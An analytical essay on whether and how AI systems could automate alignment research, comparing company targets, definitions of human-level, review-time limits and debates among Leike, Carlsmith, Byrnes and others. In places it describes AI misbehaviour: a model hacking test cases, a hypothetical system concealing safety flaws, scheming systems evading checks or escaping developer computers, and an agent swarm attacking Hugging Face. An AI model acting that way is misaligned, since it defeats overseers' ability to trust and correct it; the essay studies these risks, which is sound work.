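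| **Autonomy** | Under human direction | Under human supervision | Not set, but people can follow its work | Complete for replacement, not set for acceleration | Not set |
| **Trust condition** | None in the definition | To be built "safely", with no standard given | The team trusts it more than itself | None, but meeting it calls for safeguards | No specific condition for a safety researcher |
| **Date** | September 2026, reached according to OpenAI | March 2028 | None, but "in sight" in January 2026 | None, met in November 2026 according to Anthropic | None |
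| **Test** | Internal measurements | Not given | Audits for trust, no single test of skill | Ability to replace staff, or pace of progress, observed or expected | None |
| **Who judges** | OpenAI | Not stated | The alignment team | Anthropic, with some outside review | Not stated |

Of these targets, only Leike's requires both skill at alignment research and trustworthiness. It is also the only one that comes from an individual's newsletter, and it has no date.

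In 2022, OpenAI expected a narrow system to be easier to align than a general one. It gives up that advantage by aiming for an AI researcher that can improve any part of a model. Leike has also moved toward a general system, since the automated alignment researcher in the 2026 post is an improved version of Claude, a general-purpose model. The two targets still differ in what would count as success. If OpenAI had a system in March 2028 that made its models much more capable but was no help in aligning them, it could reasonably say that it had built an automated AI researcher, but the system would not qualify as Leike's automated alignment researcher.

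### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a definition and then decided that they had met it. OpenAI published its definition alongside its announcement. Altman had not defined "intern-level" in his prediction the previous autumn, as Engadget quotes it. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, has described some of its methods, and thinks the law should require developers to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. But it cited no outside evaluator who agreed that it had reached intern level.

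The two companies have different reasons to be biased. OpenAI had promised an intern by a certain month, so reaching the target on time was good news for it. Meeting Anthropic's threshold brings the company extra work and worries investors, so it may be tempted to find that the threshold has not been met. Its November statement is therefore somewhat more believable as an admission, but it is also more important to know whether Anthropic could have made the statement sooner.

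METR's review is the main outside check on either decision so far, but it covered Anthropic's July models, not the forecasts behind the November statement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor key measures of progress and report incidents.

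## What "human-level" can mean for this system

An independent evaluator with full access to a developer's records would still have to choose a standard for "human-level". The term could refer to how much of the work the system does, how well it does each task, whether a team would want it as a colleague, or how much research it produces. A system might meet one of these standards years before another. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, writes in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time to reach it.

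### Four readings

Leike's figure of 99% is a share of the work. On the share-of-tasks reading, a system is human-level once it can do a stated share of the field's tasks as well as the people who usually do them. The simplest way to weight the tasks is by working time. If alignment researchers worked 1,000 hours last month and the system could have done the work for 900 of those hours, the share is 90%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how their researchers spend their time, which would supply some of the data. The system doesn't have to meet any standard on the remaining tasks, because people still do them.

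The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" for AI labor that safely does "all the cognitive tasks involved in alignment research" at least as well as top human experts. A system that falls short of those experts on even one task does not qualify. This is much stricter than Leike's MVP of 2022, which only had to speed up the research. Carlsmith notes, however, that an MVP that matches top experts and works faster is still only a speed-up, and that the plan makes the most sense if the system is at least somewhat better than they are. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from his visit to Anthropic in April 2025, puts the level more loosely as "human parity or better".

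On the colleague reading, a system is human-level if a team with one post to fill, having worked with both, would choose it over a human researcher of a stated seniority who costs the same. Anthropic's alignment managers answered a related question when they said how many staff they would give up to keep their AI tools, but they were valuing a whole set of tools, not a candidate for one job. Carlsmith contrasts the alignment MVP with a similar milestone proposed by Josh Clymer, an AI that people trust to replace human researchers. A team might have an MVP and still not be ready to replace any of its researchers.

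On the team-output reading, a system is human-level if as many copies as a stated budget will buy, working without human researchers, can produce research at least as valuable as a stated human team would in the same time. How the copies do the work doesn't matter. The replacement route in Anthropic's safety policy comes close to this, with the company's whole research staff as the team and a limit of five times the cost. Cotra has used a similar test for AI research in general, which is met if the leading company's progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it fired all of its technical staff.

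A system could pass that test while remaining worse than people at some of the tasks. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt makes this point about safety work, where an AI might compensate for its weaknesses with its strengths. For example, it might be slow to see why an experiment failed but able to run fifty variations to make the reason obvious.

A field can also automate nearly all of its work and still fail the team-output test completely. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but if people stopped working on farms, the machines would sit idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra names three later stages. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can make some progress alone, however slowly, and "parity" when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy",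 removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer. If AI systems did 99% of the hours in alignment research but could make no progress without the remaining 1%, the field would not have reached even adequacy.

### From working time to research output

The share-of-tasks reading has the advantage that it leads to a prediction about output. Suppose that a unit of research, such as one finished experiment with its write-up, takes people T hours. An AI system takes over a share f of that time, and its own time is free, meaning that it costs nothing and nobody has to wait for it. Each unit now takes (1 − f)T hours of human work. A team with H hours available used to finish H/T units and can now finish H/((1 − f)T). Dividing the new figure by the old one gives the output multiple:

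1/(1 − f)

Automating 90% of the team's time lets it produce 10 times as much research. Automating 99% lets it produce 100 times as much, and automating 99.9% lets it produce 1,000 times as much. The multiple depends entirely on the work left for people, so each further tenfold increase requires automating nine-tenths of that work. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can become.

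The quantity f is a share of hours, not of tasks. If a system can do 99 of a team's 100 tasks, but the last one takes a tenth of everyone's week, f is 0.9 and the multiple is 10.

Machine time is also limited. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the usual work of fixing a problem in a model as a slow loop of proposing a method, running the experiment, and checking that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable. An AI system can propose the method in seconds, but the training run takes as long as before. In the AXRP interview, Leike pointed out that the largest runs take a few months. Running a thousand times as many experiments would also take about a thousand times the computing power, though a system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them.

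The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking what the system has done. Let r be the human review time for each hour of human work that the system replaces. If a researcher needs two hours to review what would have been a 40-hour week of work, r is 0.05. Each unit of research then takes (1 − f)T hours of work that people still do themselves, plus rfT hours of review, and the output multiple becomes:

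1/((1 − f) + rf)

| Share of time automated | No review | r = 0.01 (36 seconds per hour) | r = 0.05 (3 minutes per hour) | r = 0.2 (12 minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| **99%** | 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| **99.9%** | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| **Upper limit** | None | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The multiple can't exceed 1/r, however much of the work the system does. At three minutes of review per hour, a team that goes from automating 99% of its time to 99.9% raises its output only from about 17 times the original level to just under 20. If it stayed at 99% and halved the review time, its output would rise to about 29 times. Past a certain point, then, the team gains more from making the system's work quicker to check than from making the system a better researcher.

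The easiest way to halve review time is to review half as much. This gets around the cap, but people then understand less of their own project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the automation measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* covers what staff understand. A company can study its defects afterward and see how much human attention each piece of work had received, but that evidence arrives late, and there is no agreed level at which automation has gone too far. Cotra described the same dilemma in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that checking everything slows the work down, while relying on AI systems without good enough safeguards could give them the power to take over.

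### Three hard cases

Each of the following systems would be human-level on at least one reading of the term. For the share-of-tasks reading, the table uses Leike's 99%, with tasks weighted by hours and review counted as human work.

| | Share of tasks | Every task at top-expert level | Colleague | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superb at experiments, poor at choosing them** | Passes if choosing takes under 1% of the time | Fails | Passes as an engineer, fails as a research lead | Fails, unless trying everything is cheap |
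| **As good as a good researcher, but a thousand copies share the same errors** | Passes | Fails | Passes for the first copy | Passes on volume, fails where researchers need to catch each other's errors |
| **Excellent, but needs a human check at each step** | Passes if the checks take under 1% of the time | Passes | Passes if the checks are short | Fails |

A system that is superb at running experiments but poor at choosing them fails Carlsmith's standard, since choosing an experiment is one of the cognitive tasks involved in research. In the blackmail project, such a system might have flawlessly compared forty sets of honeypot transcripts without thinking to try giving advice to users. Whether a team would accept it as a colleague depends on the role the team needs to fill. A team with more ideas than engineers would be delighted to have it, but not one that had just lost its research lead.

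On the share-of-tasks reading, whether the system counts as human-level depends on how the team spends its time. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike estimates that decisions requiring taste take up a very small fraction of that time. If the fraction is 1%, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, the system qualifies and the formula predicts a hundredfold increase in output. But a researcher who used to choose one experiment a week, and had the rest of the week to think about it, would now have to choose a hundred, one every 24 minutes. The hundredth choice is unlikely to be as good as the first. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each unit of research as equally valuable, however many the team produces.

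Such a system can do a lot when people have already chosen the right problems and ways to measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, research agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one known failure, such as deception or flattery, and benchmarks specified in advance determined whether a fix worked. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied. The agents didn't have to notice that deception was worth studying or decide how to measure it. A human team normally does both, so a system that couldn't would fail the team-output test unless it had the resources to try nearly everything and could reliably pick out the results that mattered.

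The system whose copies share the same errors is harder to judge, because the problem only arises when there are many copies. A single copy does a good researcher's work, so it passes if the test is the share of tasks it can do, and a team should be glad to hire it. It might be more useful than another person if its mistakes differ from those its colleagues make. A second copy adds less, because it will miss whatever the first one missed. As described, the system fails Carlsmith's standard because a good researcher is not a top expert. If each copy did match a top expert, the system could pass that standard on every task even though its copies still shared the same errors.

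How much that matters depends on what the copies are for. A thousand copies working on a thousand separate questions do a thousand researchers' work, with the same blind spot in every answer. If they all work on one question, most of the advantage of having a thousand disappears. Suppose that each copy estimates how often a new model will deceive its users, and the developer averages the estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average from this many independent researchers:

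n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judgments. A million copies would be worth about the same, because the number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. People's errors also correlate, because researchers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so a thousand people would also be worth fewer than a thousand independent judgments. But Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for copies of a model, which have the same weights, training and data. A thousand copies could therefore produce as many papers as a thousand people but be much worse at noticing that the field had made a mistake.

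The last system does excellent work, but a person has to check each step before it can continue. It is the only one of the three that passes Carlsmith's standard, which is about the quality of the work and allows for supervision. It fails the team-output test, at least without its human checkers, because it stops when they leave. The results on the other two readings depend on how long the checks take. If each check takes 5% as long as the work it covers, the system fails Leike's 99% standard, but a team gets 40 hours of work for every two it spends checking and would probably hire the system anyway, since new human researchers need supervision too. If checking a step takes as long as doing it, the team gains nothing.

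### Whether it is automation if people are still needed

Carlsmith intended the standard to allow for a system like this. The essay distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the quality or safety of the research. An MVP can exist well before hand-off, and Carlsmith thinks even a system far better than human researchers might in principle still depend on human supervision. The Anthropic talk compares an MVP to having digital copies of the brains of one's favorite alignment researchers. The copies would do research as good as the originals', but people might still want to check it.

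Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that this was confusing, arguing that a process isn't really automated if it still requires humans. Carlsmith wants an MVP partly so that alignment research can keep up if AI systems speed up capabilities research. The plan therefore needs a way to turn a lot of computing power into a lot of alignment research very quickly. Byrnes also doubted that a system that still needed people could do this.

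Byrnes also found an inconsistency in what the system has to do. Elsewhere, Carlsmith writes about AI systems performing limited tasks with short-term targets, which is less frightening than AI systems pursuing long-term plans. But an MVP performs every cognitive task in alignment research, including making sure that all the pieces add up to a workable plan, which a system that only did limited tasks would leave to somebody else.

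Byrnes's broader concern was that the essay might contain an unintentional "shell game" about which alignment work happens before the MVP exists and which happens after. Carlsmith argues that an MVP is easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, or at most equally hard, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify as an MVP and weaker systems probably would too. He also argues that an MVP would be extremely helpful for the rest of the problem. Both claims are plausible, but they may be plausible about different systems. Readers may imagine a modest assistant with people around to catch its mistakes when they judge how hard an MVP is to build, then a research institute running at many times human speed when they judge what it could do next. If the modest assistant can be built without the difficult conceptual work but can't be expected to do that work, the plan doesn't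 assign it to anyone.

The two also disagreed about how much of this work has to come first. Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that developers could build an MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. Byrnes disagreed, but suspected this might be because Carlsmith had a less capable system in mind.

Carlsmith replied that anyone worried about a shell game could treat the alignment MVP as an AI that is ready for hand-off and can make and carry out long-term plans. Carlsmith added that very little in the essay's analysis depended on anything less, and that it was better to err on the side of caution. The essay had set hand-off aside because reaching top-human level does not force anyone to hand off. As long as people can still improve the quality or safety of the work, for instance through expensive but trusted supervision, a developer can keep them involved, and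 when to stop is a practical decision with drawbacks either way.

On speed, Carlsmith answered that people need not hold up the research if they review it only for problems that require them to step in. Even a developer who wanted people to review and understand the work could probably still speed it up radically. As for long-term planning, someone without long-term goals could still judge whether a plan is good, for example by spending five minutes on it in exchange for a piece of candy.

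The formula for review time suggests that both are partly right about speed. At three minutes of review per hour of work, a team could produce nearly 20 times as much research as before, which is a radical speed-up. But it could not turn unlimited computing power into unlimited research, which Byrnes thought the plan required. Reviewing only for problems does not remove the limit, because people still have to read the work to find them. If they read a random tenth of it, the limit rises from 20 times to 200 times, but they miss about nine-tenths of the errors that only a person would catch. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote to the essay that people would have to identify the problems before it was too late.

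There may also be a minimum amount of checking that people have to do. *Automation collapse* argues that if developers rely on empirical tests to validate alignment research done by AI systems, people will still have to do the safety assurance work, much as they would for a method written by humans. In that case, automation makes it much quicker to invent an alignment method, but not much quicker to establish that the method is safe.

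Carlsmith's offer to round up settles the ambiguity, but it means that more of the alignment work has to come before the milestone, because a hand-off-ready system is harder to build than one with people around to catch its mistakes. The essay's list of ways that automation could fail applies to both systems with little change. The claim that an MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence is less certain for a hand-off-ready system, since its developers would need to know that it did good work on tasks nobody was checking.

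Hand-off can happen in stages. Greenblatt, who calls it "deference", describes a range between treating an AI system as a possible enemy and trusting it with everything. A developer might defer to AI systems on some tasks but not others. If the systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of AI systems could take over. Full deference, as Greenblatt defines it, goes further than Carlsmith's hand-off of alignment research. The AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside threats and decide on strategy. People would be in serious trouble if these systems turned out to be badly misaligned.

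Bowkis and colleagues outline a plan that ties this decision to how AI systems perform compared with people. Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable standard is skill and judgment comparable to those of top human experts, in systems that are not scheming, meaning they do not covertly pursue goals of their own. Greenblatt thinks systems at that level might run more than 30 times faster than people. A researcher who took a day to review a result would then hold up a month of the system's work, so Greenblatt expects human contributions to become uncompetitive soon after such systems exist.

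## Whether the system must be trustworthy as well as able

A developer can safely act on an AI system's research only if the system can do the research, the system does it as well as it can, and people have good grounds for believing both. OpenAI's definition of its research intern and Anthropic's policy threshold cover only ability. Ability is the easiest of these conditions to test, because a developer can set problems with known answers and count how many the system gets right.

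A capable model can still behave badly. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first model to pass the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview, was also prone to hacking test cases, or cheating to make a program pass its tests. He adds in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

Suppose a developer gave the ordinary Claude and the evil version the same research exam, and they got the same marks. A definition based on ability would count both as automated alignment researchers, or neither. The developer then asks each of them whether a new model is safe to release. Both find a serious problem, but only the ordinary version reports it. Nobody should use the evil version. The developer would be better off with a system that couldn't do research at all, because that system couldn't produce a convincing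 report that the model was safe.

A system can also do worse than it is able to without bad intent. Carlsmith gives two likely reasons in alignment research. The field is young, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, and developers may not put in the tedious effort of adapting a model to the job. If a model does a task well when someone rewords the request, or after very little extra training, Carlsmith would say it could do the task all along.

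How much checking a system's work needs depends on people's grounds for trusting the system. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code. An ordinary review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has hidden on purpose. The review is good enough if the reviewer has separate evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, but it proves much less without that evidence.

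Leike's 2026 target includes trust, so a system could come to meet it without changing, once someone found better evidence about how it behaves. This complicates measuring progress by testing models. But developers could not use a definition without trust to decide when to start relying on the system's research, which is the purpose of building one.

### The bootstrapping argument

*Bootstrapped Alignment*, an early post on the idea, proposed using an AI too weak to cause a catastrophe to build one that was properly aligned. Its author did not like the plan but thought the alternatives were worse, since people were unlikely to stop building AI and nobody was making progress on programming an AI to be friendly from the start. Leike's version relies on five premises:

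1. A human-level system is easier to align than a superintelligence.
2. People can still understand its work.
3. If humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a system at their level.
4. Each generation of AI systems can align the next.
5. The gap between generations stays small.

It is hard to aim for human level and stop there. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that the target range is narrow, that a system below it would be of little use, and that a developer might overshoot it without noticing. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, accepted Leike's point that human-level systems are much easier to align, but asked how OpenAI would make sure its system was human-level and no more. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Leike answered that models were moving through the human range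 fairly slowly. He put GPT-4 at roughly the level of a well-read undergraduate and expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research if they were sufficiently aligned.

Even a system at the right level might be safe only in small numbers. A commenter on *Could we automate AI alignment research?* argues that people could safely run one human-level researcher at human speed without understanding how it works, but a huge system of many fast copies could go wrong in ways that are harmless in a single copy. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is consistent with this worry, although it does not show that a single agent would have behaved well.

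Leike expects people to understand a human-level system's work because it is in their own field, but he accepts that this will not last. Once people can no longer follow what models are doing, he writes, improving them will feel like raising the score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

But people can understand a piece of research without having much reason to believe it. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the answer right, and may find it harder to get such evidence about an AI system. A commenter on Leike's post added that a model makes small judgments throughout a project, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people cannot check its judgment separately from the rest of the work. Therefore, even honest errors could go unnoticed.

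Leike defended the third premise with a dilemma in his comment to Mowshowitz. If the smartest humans could solve the problem, an AI system as smart as they are should be able to solve it too. If they couldn't, no other plan that relies on human researchers would work either. This is a good argument for automating the research instead of leaving all of it to people, but it has two weaknesses. One is that a system able to solve the problem may not do so, or may not share the solution.

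The other is that the problem may be too hard for both. Simon Lermen, in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* (2025), compares alignment to an excavation. If the site is all sand, enough workers with shovels will clear it, but if there is bedrock underneath, no amount of human-level labor will. Carlsmith also considers this possible, and says that people would then have to either refrain from building superintelligence or enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. So it does matter which half of Leike's dilemma is true. If humans can't solve the problem, a developer that starts bootstrapping anyway will build more and more capable systems without finding a solution.

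Mowshowitz compares the fourth premise to a game of telephone. If system A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, the flaws in each are likely to carry over to the next. If each of ten generations has an independent 95% chance of being as well aligned as the one before, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Leike replied that flaws do not have to accumulate in this way. If a system thinks of a better training method, people can use that method to train its successor or to retrain the same model from scratch. The new system then benefits from the idea without inheriting the first one's flaws. He compared this to the creation of the first compiler, the kind of program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers could write a minimal compiler in machine code and use it to compile a better version, though nobody would write a modern compiler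 entirely that way.

This works if people can judge the new training method themselves. If they need the first system to tell them whether its successor is aligned, they are relying on its honesty and judgment, and the comparison to a game of telephone applies again. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to become very good at detecting problems that resemble past ones, but to be worse than people at noticing new ones. Leike thought that AI systems should at least have an advantage in finding problems that researchers had trained them to plant.

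In January 2026, Leike wrote that the transition from current models to an automated alignment researcher looked fairly continuous, so safeguards could improve gradually along with the models. The philosopher Will MacAskill likewise considers sudden, large leaps in intelligence unlikely. Lermen disagrees, citing Go, in which programs have gone from beginner to superhuman within days or hours. Go is a weak comparison, because a program can play itself any number of times and the rules always determine who won. But Lermen also notes that even MacAskill's slow scenario would take only months to years.

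Lack of time is probably a bigger problem for developers than sudden leaps. If AI progress reaches double its normal rate, as in Anthropic's threshold, a developer that keeps the gap between generations the same size has half as long to align each one. It could slow down to get more time, but its competitors might not slow down.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes a more general objection that does not depend on any one premise. It argues that AI companies do not know how hard alignment is, think it is too hard for them to solve, and plan to hand it to slightly superhuman AI, which nobody has ever done. The post compares them to a space agency that builds its rockets out of wood and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak. The best defense of the plan, according to the post, is that some other company would otherwise build superintelligence using even worse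 methods. That might justify going ahead, but it would not make any of the five premises more likely to be true.

### The circularity objection

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Leike what an aligned automated researcher would have left to solve, and Leike did not answer directly. Filan then asked which problems the system would have to solve that OpenAI would not already have solved in order to build it. Leike said he was not sure he understood the question. When Filan asked what problems OpenAI wanted the system to work on, Leike said it was how to align superintelligence, which he said would introduce many problems that a human-level system would not.

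Filan's questions combine two claims. One is that any system able to solve alignment would be dangerous if misaligned, and the other is that making such a system safe is most of the alignment problem. If both are true, people have to do most of the work before they get any help from the system. Mowshowitz quotes Leahy drawing that conclusion about OpenAI's plan in a Reuters interview: "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence".

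Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, bases his case for the first claim on what an alignment researcher has to know. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he lists AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and how AI systems fail. A system that understood all of these would also be well equipped to get around the people supervising it. A system that looked for ways to make people smarter might need to understand only biology, although Yudkowsky thinks even this would probably be fatal.

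Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, makes a different argument. According to a summary that Carlsmith quotes and says Soares broadly endorses, some kinds of research require researchers to keep asking what they are trying to do and why. People who ask this sometimes find that they care about something other than what they had assumed. An AI system might do the same, and its developers would have no particular reason to expect to like what it turned out to care about.

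According to Lermen, Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their book that AI systems can probably help with some interpretability research. But they think that solving alignment would take a superhuman AI, and that an AI capable of doing all the work would already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, a system that only matched human researchers could not solve alignment, so the third premise of the bootstrapping argument would not help.

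The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a version of the objection that does not require the AI to be dangerous. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position, not knowing what to ask for and unable to tell a real expert from a confident fraud.

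Wentworth argues that the usual way to fix a product, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, fails here because the client does not notice that anything has gone wrong. Josh Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), summarizes this concern, which Yudkowsky shares, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want help from AI because they do not know how to do the research, so they may train the AI to repeat their own bad ideas.

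This version is circular because people need expertise in alignment before they can get it from a machine. The circularity is a matter of degree, though, since Wentworth expects a client with a little more understanding to do a little better. A reviewer of the post replies that people can often understand an idea they could not have thought of themselves. The reviewer thinks a very cautious developer who takes one step at a time and thinks hard about each proposal might get some use out of the AI's work.

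### Replies to the objection

One way to avoid the circle is to use systems that can do only part of the job. In a post from December 2022, which Mowshowitz quotes, Leike gave the example of an AI that proves mathematical theorems. A simple program can check every proof, so people do not have to trust the AI. The AI would speed up any alignment research that relies on formal mathematics. Mowshowitz agreed that such a system would be useful and could be safe, but asked why anyone would call it a human-level researcher. Somebody else would still have to decide which theorems mattered.

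Leike's proposal to divide the research into small tasks is meant to avoid the circle too. In support, he cited an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematical argument gave better results than rewarding only the final answer. Carlsmith adds that even if alignment research has a long-term goal, each AI system that contributes to it does not need one. A system working on interpretability also may not need to know much about its own situation. If so, developers could leave out some of the traits that would make it dangerous. But the argument is weaker for a system that decides what to do next.

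Researchers call the performance lost by working this way the alignment tax. Leike thought this loss acceptable for a system with no market rivals, but the automated researcher is in a race with the AI systems that do capabilities research. In a 2023 discussion with Leike that Mowshowitz reproduces, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, said that a system may also perform much worse if its developer approves each step it proposes instead of rewarding it for results, because the system knows things about the consequences that its supervisors do not. He considered a large difference in performance a warning sign in itself, since it suggests such a gap in knowledge.

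Christiano had replied to Yudkowsky more directly in comments on Leike's 2022 proposal. He wrote that Yudkowsky had never really explained why any AI smart enough to help with alignment would inevitably be trying to kill people. He added that Yudkowsky had once expected it to be very hard to get an AI to understand human language, but this had turned out to be much easier than building an AI that could kill everyone.

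Christiano still did not think people could leave alignment to AI. He warned that AI systems might be worse at alignment than at causing trouble, and that people might be unable to tell what counts as progress. Some of the research might also have to happen in a fixed order, in which case a burst of AI labor at the end could not make up for a late start. He concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

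Events have supported Christiano on the more routine parts of the work. Claude took over most of the Anthropic alignment team's coding without being a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about solving the whole problem is harder to test, because people still chose the questions and interpreted the results in projects such as the blackmail study.

In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that someone could believe that aligning a human-level researcher is most of the problem, but is skeptical, expecting superintelligence to bring "a bunch of distinctive challenges". For example, a superintelligence might be able to take over as soon as it exists, or alter its own internal workings to defeat the tools people use to examine it. A human-level researcher is much less likely to have such options. In the AXRP interview, Leike also mentioned speed and scale, and said that people would want more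 confidence in the result than experiments alone can provide.

I find this the most convincing answer to Filan, but it comes at a price.

If superintelligence brings new difficulties, an automated researcher will still have plenty to do. But alignment methods that worked on the researcher may then fail on its more capable successors, which makes it harder to believe that each generation can align the next.

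Developers may also be able to build the first automated researcher without fully solving alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that even if people can't solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misalignment when it appears. This lowers the standard of trustworthiness for the first system, provided that the safeguards catch misalignment before it causes serious damage.

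### Using a system that people do not trust

Carlsmith describes three ways to get safe alignment research even though capable AI systems might scheme. The first systems able to do the research may not scheme. If they would scheme, developers may be able to detect or prevent it. Failing that, people could use systems that might be scheming, but they would have to check the work closely enough to catch deliberate flaws, get the systems to perform as well as they can, and cut off opportunities to cause harm, such as escaping from the developer's computers.

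Carlsmith says that relying on scheming systems should scare us, and that we should first look for a different plan. If developers rely on them anyway, he says, they should do so only temporarily and aim to get enough research out of them to rule out scheming in later systems.

How much trust a system needs therefore depends on how well people can check its work. A developer can use a theorem from a completely untrusted system if a proof checker accepts it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting empirical alignment research, which people can test with further experiments, from systems that might be scheming. Conceptual alignment research, such as deciding what a safety test should measure, is harder to get from such systems because experiments and formal proofs do little to show whether the answer is right.

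## Whether alignment research is a separate skill

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also do alignment research. If so, a developer would not need to build a separate automated alignment researcher, because it could assign some copies of its automated AI researcher to alignment.

The plan is less promising if alignment research is a separate skill. That could mean that it takes mental abilities that capabilities research doesn't, that it consists of different tasks, or that people have to judge its results differently. Any one of these can be true without the others.

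For example, the blackmail project required writing emails in which an employee plans to wipe the company's AI. Capabilities researchers rarely have to do this, but it takes no unusual ability. Claude wrote the scenarios, and a model that can write ordinary office emails can write these too.

Different abilities can be judged by the same measure. Some capabilities researchers write very fast code for AI chips, while others invent new neural network designs. Few people are good at both, but the cost of training a model to a given level of performance can show whether either kind of work has succeeded.

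Two projects can also involve the same tasks and abilities but differ in how people judge the results. Suppose an engineer trains one model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes and another to tell fewer lies. The code and the daily work might be almost identical. An answer key shows whether the arithmetic has improved, but counting lies requires knowing what the model believes, which Hopkins and colleagues found hard to establish even with a careful procedure.

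OpenAI's plan would run into a different problem depending on how alignment research differs from other AI research. If alignment research takes different abilities, the automated AI researcher may lack them. If only the tasks differ, it may just need examples, tools and an instruction to do the work. If the difference is in how results are judged, OpenAI could have a system with every ability the work requires and still be unable to tell whether its results were good.

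### Three ways to divide the field

In the AXRP interview, Leike sorted the tasks of alignment research into two groups. The first is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as setting up and running experiments and looking at the results, which people would also do if they only wanted to make models more capable. The second is everything else, including deciding how to make progress in interpretability, which experiments would improve scalable oversight, and what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, so his team's job was to automate the rest. He thought the rest was a lot of work because alignment was still a vague and confusing problem and experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

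The boundary between the two groups is blurry. Leike put designing experiments in the engineering group and deciding which experiments to run in the group for everything else, but a researcher often does both in the same hour.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people judge success by a clear measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users. In "normal science", the questions are less clear-cut, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which explanation fits the results, but people can use further experiments or mathematics to answer them. One of Carlsmith's examples is a study in which researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods don't help much, so people have to rely on thought and argument. Philosophy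 is mostly like this, as are attempts to predict the distant future.

Research can move between these categories. The original 2018 proposal for debate was conceptual because no AI system could argue well enough to try it. Researchers can now run debates between language models and see whether the judges reach the right answer.

The newest division comes from the research organization Forethought. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work because automating each would require something different. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research improves people's understanding of what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training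 data for examples that might teach it to cheat. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

The following table applies each set of definitions to the same six kinds of work.

| | Leike (2023) | Carlsmith (2025) | Cotton-Barratt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing and running training code** | Engineering | Part of number-go-up work and normal science | Empirical or direct |
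| **Improving a model's score on a fixed test** | Engineering | Number-go-up | Empirical if the aim is to learn what works, direct if it is to fix the model |
| **Finding out why a model misbehaves** | Some of each | Normal science | Empirical |
| **Choosing or designing a measure** | Everything else | Normal science if experiments can expose a bad measure, otherwise conceptual | Conceptual |
| **Checking a model's training data before use** | Mostly engineering | Depends on whether a test can show that the check worked | Direct |
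| **Deciding what to aim for** | Everything else | Conceptual | Conceptual |

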